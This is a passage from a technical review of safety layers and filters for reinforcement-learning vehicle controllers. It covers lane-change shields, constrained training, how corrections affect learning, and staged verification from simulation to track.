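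The track test is useful evidence that a filter can run fast enough on a real car and cope with real tyres and steering. It is weaker evidence for cruise control, because the edge of a track does not move. The hardest number to choose for a cruise controller is how sharply the vehicle ahead might brake, and an empty track cannot test it. A more relevant test would put the learning controller behind a towed soft target that brakes harder than the layer's assumed limit, and record whether the car stops in time.

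## Does it also work for lane changes, junctions and evasive steering?

Safety layers have stopped learned policies from causing collisions during lane changes in simulated motorway traffic, but only under more assumptions than cruise control needs. There is much less evidence for junctions. Trials on full-size cars have taken place away from traffic, mostly with a human driving instead of the policy.

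### What changes when the car can steer

A cruise controller tracks one vehicle and chooses one number, whereas a car changing lanes has to fit between two vehicles in the new lane while still keeping its distance in the old one. The policy of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, takes 16 numbers as input, 12 of which are the distances and relative speeds of six surrounding vehicles. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), computing a safe set exactly on a grid is practical for at most six continuous variables. With more variables, engineers must either approximate the set or compute only the part they need while the car is moving.

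The layer also has to allow for other drivers' intentions. The driver in the next lane may stay there or move over, and a layer designed only for the more likely choice will fail when the driver makes the other one.

Braking, the usual backup in car following, can be dangerous at a junction. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and its front bumper is 2 metres from a 3.5-metre-wide lane that crosses its path. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 6.25 metres, so the car would stop across the lane. If it kept going, it would clear the lane in about a second. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff list an earlier method for junctions as having no guarantee because it assumes that braking is always safe.

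Steering and braking also share the tyres' grip. If the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² in total, a car braking at 6 m/s² has only about 5.3 m/s² left for steering, because the two combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle.

### Predicting every place a car could be

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff work at the Technical University of Munich, where Althoff's group uses *set-based prediction*. The layer calculates a region that contains every position another vehicle could reach, rather than guessing its path. The group assumes that vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 11.5 m/s². A car travelling at 30 m/s could then be 37 to 83 metres further on after two seconds, and could reach any lane of the motorway if the same limit applied sideways. A planned trajectory is safe if it stays outside all these regions the whole time.

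Regions this large would leave hardly any road to drive on, so the layer shrinks them by assuming that other drivers follow certain traffic rules. It assumes, for example, that they do not reverse and that some of them keep a safe distance from the learner's car. If a driver visibly breaks one of these rules, Wang and Althoff's version loosens or drops the assumption.

### Removing unsafe lane changes

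In the lane-change study, the policy chooses between moving left, moving right and continuing in its lane. Before each choice, the layer does the following:

1. It generates possible trajectories for each action, up to 2.7 seconds long.
2. It adds full braking to the end of each trajectory. The car never carries out this braking, but the layer uses it to check that the car would still be able to stop safely.
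3. It compares the result with the predicted regions and removes every action that has no safe trajectory.
4. It lets the policy choose from the remaining actions. If there are none, a verified adaptive cruise controller takes over in the current lane.

This last step is a *fail-safe manoeuvre*, a backup that the researchers have already proved safe.

Krasowski and colleagues used 5.1 hours of traffic from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, split into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. They replaced one vehicle in each scenario with the learner, whose goal was to reach the position where that vehicle had ended up. They trained an ordinary neural network and one with a memory of earlier states on 80% of the scenarios, and tested both on the rest.

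| Policy | Tests in which it caused a collision | Tests in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Network with memory, no layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary network, with layer | 0% | 75.4% |
| Network with memory, with layer | 0% | 87.5% |

The ordinary network missed its goal in about a quarter of the tests with the layer and in 3% without it, a larger difference than the researchers suggest when they call the success rates comparable. They acknowledge that the policy is more cautious than normal drivers in dense traffic, where the predicted regions leave little free space.

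The difference in collisions is also small in absolute terms. If the scenarios did not overlap, the test set contained roughly 290 of them, so each policy without a layer caused only two to four collisions. Chance could produce such a difference, so the main evidence for the layer is its proof.

That proof assumes very good brakes. The study's safe-distance formula uses a response time of 0.32 seconds and braking of 11.5 m/s² for both cars. At 30 m/s, this gives a gap of 9.6 metres, compared with 41.8 metres under the RSS values used earlier. If the learner's car could brake at only 6 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s², the gap would have to be 28 metres.

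Krasowski and colleagues also tried adding and removing the layer after training. Policies trained without it caused no collisions when the researchers added it, and reached the goal in 87% of tests. Policies trained with it collided in 23% and 27% of tests when the researchers removed it, so a carmaker that trained a policy this way would have to keep the layer in the finished car.

With the layer, a training step took 5.46 seconds on average, almost 49 times as long as the 0.112 seconds without it. Training with the layer needed only a third as many steps, so total computing time rose less, by a factor of 16 according to the researchers.

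### Checking continuous steering and speed

A short list of actions rules out many good manoeuvres. In Wang and Althoff's later method, the policy instead proposes a continuous trajectory for the next two seconds, and the layer replaces it with the nearest safe one. The car is meant to plan again every 0.4 seconds, in four stages:

1. Predict the regions that other vehicles could occupy during the next two seconds.
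2. Calculate a safe set for the end of that time, in which the car is far enough from the vehicles ahead and behind to allow for emergency braking.
3. Find the *driving corridors*, which are the areas the car can drive through to reach the safe set without entering a forbidden region.
4. Within a corridor, find the speeds closest to the policy's proposal, and then the closest steering.

If the layer finds no solution, the car continues along its last verified trajectory. If it reaches the end of that trajectory without a new one, an emergency rule applies full braking or full acceleration.

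Calculating speed before steering keeps both problems simple, but the layer can miss a safe manoeuvre. Wang and Althoff note that steering may be impossible at the chosen speeds but possible at others. They also leave out safe states that depend on swerving into the next lane, because including them would take more computation and added little room in their motorway data. The method can still steer around traffic, but its guarantee does not rely on last-moment evasive steering.

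Wang and Althoff compared this reachability layer with Wang's earlier barrier-function layer. Both layers corrected random actions, with planning horizons from 0.04 to 4 seconds for the barrier layer. The barrier layer's share of unsafe runs rose as the horizon grew, while the reachability layer had no unsafe runs at any horizon tested. The barrier layer assumes that vehicles ahead brake as hard as possible in their own lanes. In one example, this assumption covers what another car could do for 0.4 seconds but misses a lane change within a second. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the barrier layer, because its calculation suits a single short step and Wang and Althoff had to extend it to longer plans.

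They then trained a policy on highD scenarios lasting 40 seconds each. With the layer, the policy learned much faster and never caused a collision or left the road during training. Without the layer, it crashed or left the road in almost every drive during the first third of training. Wang and Althoff say the layer does not impair performance, but they show the trained policy's success only as a learning curve, so a small drop in performance is hard to rule out.

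The layer is not yet fast enough, because each check took 473 milliseconds on average on a server and there are only 400 milliseconds between plans. Predicting where other vehicles could be took the largest share, 185 milliseconds. Wang and Althoff expect a version written entirely in C++ to run faster. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) find that few embedded real-time systems, such as the computers in cars, include checks of this kind. Their design adds a *time safeguard*, which monitors whether a planner's outputs are physically possible and consistent over time.

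### Ford's two filters

Engineers at Ford tried a simpler approach to motorway driving in *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues, 2022). Once a second, the policy selects a speed action (accelerate, hold speed, brake or brake hard) and a lane action (stay in lane, move left or move right).

Their first filter uses hand-written rules. The gap to another vehicle must exceed a fixed minimum plus the closing speed multiplied by a set time. If the car is too close to the one ahead, the filter holds the speed, brakes or brakes hard, depending on the time to collision. During a lane change, it keeps checking the vehicle ahead and those in the new lane, and it can abort the manoeuvre. The Munich lane-change policy has to finish any lane change it starts, so the check beforehand must cover the whole manoeuvre.

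Ford's simulator placed up to 30 other cars on a circular three-lane road. The policy learned to drive acceptably after about 2,000 drives with the filter, but it never did without the filter and always ended up in a collision. The Munich policies learned to avoid most collisions without a layer, so Ford's result does not show that RL always needs one. The trained Ford policy drove faster on average than conventional controllers in light traffic, but not in heavy traffic, where changing lanes was seldom safe or useful.

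Nageshrao and colleagues call the rule-based filter "brittle" because its rules cover only the dangers engineers thought of. Their replacement uses barrier functions for vehicles on every side. The gap ahead must be at least 6 metres plus the distance the car travels in one second, or 36 metres at 30 m/s. When two vehicles are side by side, their centres must be at least 3.15 metres apart.

This filter has to choose between braking and steering, and it compares the distance each would need:

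distance to brake = v² / (2b)
distance to steer = v × √(2w / s)

Here v is the closing speed, b the hardest braking, s the hardest sideways acceleration, and w the sideways distance required. The table uses Ford's value of 3.15 metres for w, and illustrative values of 8 m/s² for b and 4 m/s² for s.

| Closing speed | Distance to brake | Distance to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.3 m | 12.5 m |
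| 20 m/s | 25.0 m | 25.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.3 m | 37.6 m |

At high closing speeds, a car can steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop, if there is space beside the obstacle. The filter calculates one correction that passes the nearest threat on the left and another that passes it on the right, and generally takes the smaller. To avoid swerving back and forth, it changes sides only if the other side's penalty falls below half the current side's. If neither side works, the car brakes as hard as it can.

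In difficult cases, the filter may find a solution by letting the car leave the road briefly or by ignoring a conflicting requirement about a vehicle behind. These compromises are sensible, but they mean that the filter cannot guarantee every condition at once. Ford demonstrates the filter in three simulated situations, where it prevents a lane change into a car in the blind spot, steers around a car that cuts in, and avoids a stationary car while slowing for another. Each is a single example, so they show how the filter behaves but do not provide a collision rate.

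### What "no collisions" leaves out

All of these results depend on how the other vehicles behave and on which collisions the researchers count.

| Study | Assumption about other drivers | Treatment of collisions caused by others | Source of other vehicles' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues | They stay within physical limits and follow certain traffic rules | Left out of the evaluation | Drone recordings |
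| Wang and Althoff | They obey traffic law | Counted separately | Drone recordings |
| Nageshrao and colleagues | They never run into the car ahead in their lane | Rear-end collisions of this kind cannot happen | Simulator |

The recorded vehicles in the Munich studies cannot react to the learner. If the learner brakes earlier than the driver it replaced, the car behind carries on as it did in the recording and may hit it. Many of these collisions would not happen on a road, because the driver behind would brake, but some would. In Wang and Althoff's test with random actions, 11.5% of all scenarios, or about one in seven of the drives that the layer was able to start, ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. A trained policy may do better than random actions, but "no collisions" here means that the learner caused none, and other vehicles may still have hit it.

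Wang and Althoff also removed 464 of their 2,816 scenarios, almost one in six, because the layer could not find a safe speed profile from the starting position. These were ordinary motorway situations that real drivers had been in, and a car on the road would have to handle them.

None of the three studies tests whether the car can detect the vehicles around it. Wang and Althoff allow for errors of 0.1 m in the position and 0.1 m/s in the speed of the learner's own car, but not for a vehicle that the sensors miss.

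Collision counts are easier to interpret when the obstacles stand still, as road boundaries do. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a deliberately undertrained policy in four road layouts. Without the filter, the policy hit the road boundaries an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times. With the filter, it never hit them.

Starting positions matter for road-keeping too. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) adds a filter to a learned steering policy and checks each command with a short simulation. The filter made almost no difference from ordinary starts, where the typical error was 0.386 metres with it and 0.387 metres without it. From starts up to 4.2 metres off the path, it intervened often but could not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor. The paper therefore presents the filter as a practical aid rather than a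 formal safety certificate.

### Late observations and pedestrians

Realistic driving simulators can test other problems, such as delayed observations and pedestrians. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's (2025) doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, describes a shield that treats each observation as out of date and permits only actions that are safe given everything that could have happened since. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, for example, a car approaching a junction at 15 m/s is 4.5 metres further on than it appears. Cano Córdoba tested the shield in the Carla simulator.

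He also built a probabilistic shield for automated valet parking, with separate models of the car and a pedestrian, and compared it with automatic emergency braking. A parking car may have to pass close to people, and if the shield guarded against every movement a pedestrian could make, the car might never leave its space. Limiting the probability of a collision instead lets the car move, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and show that real pedestrians behave like the model.

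### Trials on physical vehicles

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is working on layers for learned controllers that steer and control speed. Ahmic, Ultsch and colleagues presented this work in *Predictive Safeguarding and Performance Monitoring for Learning-based Vehicle Motion Controllers* at a conference in Australia in November 2025. DLR restricts the full text to its own staff, and the public catalogue entry gives no results and mentions no vehicle trial.

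Tests on physical vehicles began at a much smaller scale. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) used a filter to keep a miniature remote-controlled car on the track. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) went further and trained a racing policy on board the vehicle. Its filter ended an attempt if the vehicle pointed too far from the intended direction, which gave a separate control program more time to intervene before the vehicle reached a barrier. The permitted angle grew after each successful lap and shrank after the vehicle left the track.

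*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) reports the hardest test of a safety layer's steering on a full-size car. On a closed skidpad, a professional driver tried to steer an electric passenger car out of a permitted corridor while the filter resisted. When the filter intervened near the edge, the car steered in the driver's intended direction only 12% to 37% of the time, so the filter often reversed the driver's command instead of just weakening it. In the oval-track trial described earlier, *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* reports steering corrections of up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) at the road wheels.

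A human driver is a reasonable substitute for an unsafe policy, because the filter receives steering commands either way. In a driver assistance product, however, R171 requires that the driver can override the system at any time. The filter could still reverse a policy's steering, but it would have to yield when the driver takes the wheel.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), a learned policy controlled a production car during evasive manoeuvres on a slippery test surface and kept a larger safety margin than a baseline method. However, the researchers used reachability analysis to guide training, so the trial is not evidence about a separate layer that corrects the policy while the car is driving.

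## How does a safety layer change what the policy learns?

Krasowski and colleagues trained lane-change policies with a safety layer, and the policies collided in about a quarter of tests after the layer was removed. The layer had kept the cars safe during training, but the policies had not learned to drive safely without it. Whether a policy comes to rely on the layer this much depends largely on what the training procedure records when the layer changes an action. Designers can also omit the layer and build safety into the learning objective.

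### Penalties and limits

The simplest way to do this is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − λc

Here r is the task reward, c is a cost that measures danger, and λ is a fixed weight. Because the penalty is finite, the learner can trade safety for task reward. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, gives a motorway policy 1,000 points for reaching its goal and deducts 1,000 for a collision or 200 for running out of time. Ignoring smaller terms, a policy that reaches the goal in 90% of drives and crashes in the other 10% averages 800 points. A policy that never crashes but runs out of time in 20% of drives averages 760, so training favours the policy that crashes.

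A heavier penalty would reverse the order, but the designer has to guess how heavy it should be. In *constrained training*, the designer sets a limit on the cost instead:

maximise J(reward) subject to J(cost) ≤ d

J(reward) is the expected total reward of a drive, J(cost) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. Both totals usually discount later steps. A common way to solve this problem is to turn the weight λ into a *multiplier* that training adjusts as it goes:

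λ ← max(0, λ + η[J(cost) − d])

The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, at a speed set by η.

The limit applies to an average over many drives, so a policy can meet it and still crash. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, use a cost that is zero when the headway is at least 1.2 seconds and rises steadily to 1 as the gap closes. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 1 per drive, ignoring discounting, and compare two policies for a car travelling at 20 m/s with steps of a tenth of a second:

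| Policy | What happens in 100 drives | Average cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In 99 drives the headway stays above 1.2 s. In one, the gap closes from 24 m to zero in two seconds and the car crashes. | 0.1 | Yes |
| B | In every drive the headway is 1.08 s for three seconds, and the car never crashes. | 3 | No |

The designer could rule out policy A by adding a cost of 1,000 for each crash, but a policy that crashed once in 2,000 drives would still pass, with an average cost of about 0.5. The limit also applies to the policy that training is meant to produce. As Huang and colleagues point out, it does not necessarily prevent individual dangerous actions early in training, before the learner can reliably estimate what is safe.

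Huang and colleagues trained two standard constrained methods to change lanes in simulated traffic. After training, one crashed in 5–6% of test drives and the other in 6–9%, depending on how dense the traffic was. In traffic replayed from recordings of an American motorway, the rates were 15% and 39%, although the recorded vehicles could not brake to avoid the learner.

### A cost that looks ahead

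Headway describes danger only at the present moment. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, from Tsinghua University, instead uses a cost based on what could happen next. The task was to steer around a stationary obstacle on a surface with about a third of the grip of a dry road, where a car travelling at 15 m/s would need about 38 metres to stop.

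The team defined a number that is positive if the car overlaps the obstacle or becomes unstable. They then trained a network to estimate V, the highest value this number would reach if the car responded as well as possible. A positive V means the car can't avoid a collision or instability, even if neither has happened yet. The cost is zero when V is zero or less and rises with V to a maximum of 1.

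The data for V came from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional test drivers. About 35% of the trajectories ended in a collision. In theory, V accounts for the worst disturbance, but the network learned from the next states in the data, so it accounts only for disturbances that occurred in those drives.

The policy itself learned in simulation. To make the multiplier steadier, the team adjusted it according to the size of the present excess cost, the accumulated excess and any recent increase. They compared the full method with two variants, using ten random seeds:

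| Cost | Multiplier | Avoided the obstacle | Completed the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | Steadier version | 100% | 100% |
| Present state only | Steadier version | 100% | 70% |
| Looks ahead | Ordinary version | 100% | 90% |

To complete the manoeuvre, the car had to reach a point 40 metres beyond the obstacle without leaving the road or turning too far from its direction of travel. The forward-looking cost seems to help with this recovery, though ten seeds is a small sample. It made no difference to collisions, because no variant had any.

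The team then put the policy in a production electric car with its electronic stability control switched off. At about 15 m/s, the car passed the obstacle with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s and a peak steering angle of 5 degrees, compared with 1.24 m/s and 11 degrees for a conventional planner and controller. This is rare evidence that a policy trained with constraints can control a real car near the limit of its grip. However, the paper gives figures for only one comparison, and the obstacle did not move.

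### Which action gets the credit?

A safety layer can correct a bad action before the car carries it out, but the correction complicates learning. The car performs a different action from the one the policy proposed, so designers have to choose which of the two to pair with the result in training.

Suppose a car is closing in on a slower vehicle. The policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², but the layer requires at least 4 m/s² and applies that instead. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is −5. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards this total, called the *target*. The table shows the targets for the policy's proposal and two alternatives under three ways of giving credit. The penalty in the last column is 2 points for each m/s² of correction.

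| Proposed action | Credit the proposed action | Credit the executed action | Credit the proposed action, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | −5 | No update for this action | −11 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | −5 | No update for this action | −17 |

If the learner credits the result to the action it proposed, all three proposals look equally good because the layer turns each of them into the same braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The learner has no reason to prefer braking hard to accelerating, even though accelerating could cause a crash without the layer. The cruise control study by Li and colleagues stored its results with the proposed actions.

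If the learner credits the outcome to the executed action, it learns correctly what braking at 4 m/s² leads to. It learns nothing about braking at 1 m/s², because the car never does that in this state. If the value of braking at 1 m/s² is still its initial zero, it is higher than the −5 for braking at 4 m/s², so the learner will keep proposing the weaker braking and the layer will keep correcting it.

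Learning from an executed action that the policy would almost never choose can also destabilise training. Huang and colleagues replace the learner's actions with those of a previously trained "teacher" policy and give less weight to teacher actions that the learner was unlikely to take. When they removed this weighting, the crash rate in medium traffic rose from 1% to 5%.

A penalty for corrections can solve the problem in the example by ranking the three proposals correctly. *Safety Filtering While Training* lists several versions from earlier research, including a constant penalty for any correction and one proportional to the correction's size. A constant penalty of 6 would give both bad proposals a target of −11, so training would show that both were wrong but not that accelerating was worse.

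If the penalty for corrections by the safety layer is very small, the policy may learn to drive faster even though the layer constantly corrects it. If the penalty is very large, the policy may stay so far from the limits that it drives too cautiously. The penalty also applies when the layer is wrong, so if the layer brakes for a radar reflection from a bridge, the policy will learn to do the same.

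### Learning through the layer

Many RL methods train the policy by calculating a *gradient*, which measures how the result would change if the policy's output changed slightly. If the designer treats the safety layer as part of the car's surroundings, the learner has to learn the layer's effects by trial and error. The designer can instead make the layer the last part of the policy's network, so that training can calculate the gradient through it.

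Aliasing still occurs in this second arrangement. If the policy changes its proposed braking from 1 m/s² to 1.1 m/s², the car still brakes at 4 m/s², so the gradient is zero. When the layer corrects a combination of steering and braking, the gradient may be nonzero in some directions but is zero in the direction of the correction. *Safety Filtering While Training* adds that such layers need further assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of the system.

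A layer that switches abruptly to a backup controller is worse in this respect, because the executed action then doesn't depend on the policy at all. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) proposes a gradual transition. As the safety margin shrinks, its policy shifts towards safe behaviour and explores less, so small changes in the policy still affect the executed action.

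What the policy learns also depends on how the layer corrects actions. *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, as in the Munich lane-change study. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, for instance from a backup controller. *Projection* picks the safe action nearest to the policy's choice, as the barrier-function layers and the robust action governor do. With masking, the policy can propose only permitted actions, so the question of whether to credit the proposed or the executed action doesn't arise, but the policy also gets no experience of the masked actions.

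*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared all three methods, and replacement performed best in its benchmarks. One possible reason is that projecting to the nearest safe action often leaves the system at the edge of the safe region, where the next action may need correcting too. The survey suggests projecting to a point farther inside the region and letting the learner choose the margin. It also calls for common benchmarks, so its ranking may not hold for driving.

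### Learning speed and final performance

Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, trained a policy to follow another vehicle at a two-second headway. Their safety layer consists of two rules called *safety cages*, one for headway and one for time to collision. Each rule sets a minimum level of braking, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

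| Braking required | Headway | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 1.6 s | Above 2.5 s |
| Half | 1.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Full | 0.5 s or less | 1.0 s or less |

The required braking generally rises between these values, and the car applies the highest of three commands: the two minimums and the policy's command. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 24 metres behind a vehicle and closing at 12 m/s, the headway rule requires 0.4 and the other rule requires 0.25. If the policy proposes 0.1, the car therefore applies 0.4. An engineer can check these rules by hand, but the thresholds come without a proof that they prevent every collision.

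In 5,000 simulated drives of up to five minutes, the policy trained without the cages crashed 30 times, while the one trained with them never did. The vehicle in front made an emergency stop about once an hour, braking at 3 to 6 m/s². The policy trained with the cages lost 0.1 points at each step where it broke a cage rule. It reached the best level of reward sooner than a policy trained with cages but no penalty or one trained without cages, though all three eventually reached the same level.

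Wang also found that a layer helped a policy learn. His barrier-function layer corrected steering and acceleration in traffic recorded on German motorways. With the layer, the policy reached its goal in about half of the drives at the start of training and in 90% at the end, slightly more often than a policy trained without it. The policy with the layer caused no accidents during training, while the one without it still collided in about 5% of drives after it had stopped improving. Wang suggests that the task is easier when the policy only has to learn to reach the goal and the layer handles safety.

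*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* argues on theoretical grounds that training under a safety layer does not lower final performance if the layer is permissive enough to leave the learner free to find the best safe behaviour. The result does not cover layers that forbid good actions. The paper's experiments in two tasks are consistent with this, with no violations in training across five random seeds. The gain in learning speed was smaller in one of the tasks.

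It is less clear whether a policy needs to train with the safety layer it will use later. *FAITH* (2026), a study of learned filters, found that a policy trained without the filter's corrections performed worse, because it had not adapted to them, and tended to propose more unsafe actions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and in service, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. However, the Munich lane-change policies trained without a layer still performed well after Krasowski and colleagues added one.

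### Taking the layer away

Tests without the layer show what the policy has learned to do by itself. Wang compared a policy trained with the basic layer and another that also received a penalty for corrections:

penalty = 50 × |change in turning rate| / maximum turning rate + 50 × |change in acceleration| / maximum acceleration

If the layer changes the acceleration by half the maximum, the learner loses 25 points, so forty such corrections carry the same total penalty as one collision. The layer made much smaller corrections during training with this penalty. The table gives the results for new scenarios from the motorway recordings.

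| Training | Layer in the test | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | None | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
| Layer | On | 0% | 0% | 93.22% |
| Layer | Removed | 29.27% | 18.85% | 47.74% |
| Layer and correction penalty | On | 0% | 0% | 88.11% |
| Layer and correction penalty | Removed | 4.33% | 0.34% | 89.95% |

The policy trained with the basic layer looks excellent while the layer is active, but without it the policy crashes or leaves the road in almost half of the tests. The policy trained with the correction penalty is about as safe on its own as the one trained without a layer. The test set contained about 900 scenarios, so the two collision rates correspond to roughly 39 and 28 crashes, a difference that could be due to chance.

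The policy trained with the correction penalty thus learned roughly as much about safety as the policy without a layer learned from crashes, and it had no accidents in training. This is a strong argument for using the penalty but gives little reason to remove the layer, because a policy that collides in 4% of short motorway drives is far from safe.

Wang also tested the policies in a traffic simulator whose vehicles react to one another. Without the layer, the policy trained without the correction penalty again failed often, leaving the road in 34% of tests. With the layer on, this policy reached its goal in 69% of tests, compared with 82% for the policy trained with the penalty. On the recordings, the penalty had lowered the success rate by about five percentage points, so its effect on performance is uncertain. Wang tested only the best model from each training run.

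Kuutti and colleagues ran all their tests without the cages, and their results look more favourable. In ten hours of simulated driving, neither of their main policies crashed, whether trained with cages or without. The policy trained with cages had a longer minimum headway (1.69 seconds, compared with 1.53), although its shortest gap in metres was slightly smaller. The team then repeated the experiment with much smaller networks that they had deliberately not tuned. The network trained without cages crashed in all 120 test drives, while the one trained with cages never crashed. The network trained with cages also avoided collisions when another RL policy, which had learned to cause them, controlled the front vehicle.

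These results do not necessarily conflict with Wang's. Kuutti and colleagues rewarded a headway of two seconds, while their headway cage took effect only below 1.6 seconds, so a policy that followed the reward would stay clear of that cage. Wang rewarded the policy for reaching a goal in dense traffic, which does more to encourage driving close to the limits. The policy that Kuutti and colleagues tested had also been trained with the penalty for breaking the cage rules. They did not report the same test for the version without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the policy learned from the cages alone.

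Another option is to withdraw the help gradually. In Huang and colleagues' study, the teacher takes over for the rest of a drive once the headway cost passes a threshold. As the learner needs less help, the threshold rises and the teacher takes over less often. The final policy, driving alone, crashed in 1–2% of tests, compared with 6–9% when trained with a fixed threshold. When the researchers also removed their two other changes to the learning method, the crash rate rose to 34–39%. The teacher is a weaker safeguard than a verified layer because it acts only after the cost has become too high, and nobody has proved that it can always recover.

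### Does the layer teach safety or hide faults?

Both claims have some support. A safety layer hides faults when the learner gets no signal during training that its proposed action was wrong, as in Wang's basic version. It can lead to safer behaviour when the learner is penalised for each correction. Counting collisions with the layer on doesn't distinguish these cases, since all of Wang's policies had none.

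The *intervention rate*, the share of steps on which the layer changes the action, is more informative. If the policy is learning to drive safely, the rate should fall during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a policy to control a drifting vehicle, and the filter made large corrections early in training and fewer later. The paper illustrates this with only three episodes, so a curve covering all of training would be stronger evidence.

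The intervention rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to what the policy has learned about danger. Most training procedures reduce random exploration over time, which removes some bad proposals. Huang and colleagues report a falling rate of teacher intervention, but they also raise the threshold for intervening, so part of the fall may come from the more lenient rule. A fair measurement would therefore require saving copies of the policy at different stages of training and testing them all on the same scenarios, with exploration off and the layer's settings unchanged.

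A policy can have serious faults even if the safety layer rarely intervenes. At ten steps per second, a layer that intervenes on one step in 10,000 acts 3.6 times an hour. The policy may be quite good if these interventions are slight adjustments to the headway, but it is extremely dangerous if each one prevents a crash. Researchers can find out which is happening by restarting the simulator from each intervention and letting the policy continue without the layer.

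Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, describe a policy's own abilities more exactly by defining its *feasible set*, the states from which the policy, driving alone, would stay safe indefinitely. They estimate this set by starting with all currently safe states and repeatedly removing those from which the policy's next action leads out of the set. The layer's safe set is generally larger because it does not depend on what the policy would do. The policy needs help in states that are in the layer's set but not in the policy's.

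Guan and Li use the feasible set to decide when to correct a finished policy and when to hand back control. Their method reduced safety incidents by 48% in simulations of 1,708 city driving scenarios. The same idea could show whether the feasible set grows while a policy trains with a safety layer. This measurement would be limited because Guan and Li estimate the set with a neural network and their definition assumes no random disturbances. Testing the policy without the layer is simpler and should come first.

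## How is the trained function verified?

*Verification* means checking that a function meets its stated requirements, and *validation* means checking that those requirements are adequate in real use. Suppose a cruise controller has to avoid a collision when the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². Engineers verify this by having the car in front brake that hard, in simulation and on a track, and checking for a collision. A controller that passes may still fail validation, for example because it keeps such a long gap that other drivers constantly cut in, a problem the requirement does not cover.

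A high reward at the end of training shows only that the policy scores well on the designer's own measure in the states visited during training, so it settles neither question.

### From the simulator to the road

A trained cruise controller typically goes through four stages of testing. In simulation, the network runs on an ordinary computer and controls a modelled car. In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, it runs on the computer intended for the car, but a simulator replaces the sensors, the brakes and the traffic. Engineers then drive a real car behind a soft target on a test track, and finally supervise the function on public roads.

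The same emergency stop can look quite different at each stage. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 metres, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the controller starts braking at b m/s² after a delay of t seconds, the gap left when both cars have stopped is:

gap left = 45 + 30²/(2 × 8) − 30t − 30²/(2b)

| Stage | Delay | Braking | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 11.3 m |
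| Hardware in the loop | 0.7 s | 6 m/s² | 5.3 m |
| Test track, fully loaded car | 0.7 s | 5.5 m/s² | None: the car hits the target at about 4 m/s |

These values are invented, but the stages exist to find differences like these. The policy behaves the same way in all three rows, but the car's computer and data network add a 0.2-second delay that the simulator left out, and the loaded car brakes slightly less well than the modelled one. The developers would have to correct the simulator, retrain the policy or lengthen the headway, and then repeat the earlier stages.

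The later test stages are more realistic but produce far fewer emergencies. A simulator can run a million hard stops, whereas a track team has to reset two vehicles after each stop. Nobody can responsibly stage an emergency stop on a public road, so supervised trials there mainly reveal everyday surprises, such as a radar reflection from a bridge or a car that cuts in 25 metres ahead. From the cut-in, the team would learn that its requirement, which assumed a 45-metre gap, was too narrow.

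Supervision also hides some failures. If the test driver brakes, nobody finds out whether the controller would have braked in time. Engineers can replay the recording in simulation without the driver's action, but the result again depends on the simulator.

### A small robot partway through the stages

*Reinforcement learning for safety-critical control of an automated vehicle* (2023) describes a project that planned most of these stages for a much smaller vehicle. Virtual Vehicle Research in Graz developed the vehicle, a mobile robot called SPIDER with four individually controllable wheels, for testing driving functions. The team trained a neural policy to follow a fixed path and steer around obstacles. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

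The policy's inputs include the robot's distance from the path, its speed error, and the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle. It chooses an acceleration and a steering angle from a fixed set. The reward favours staying on the path at the target speed and penalises crashing and steering towards the nearest obstacle.

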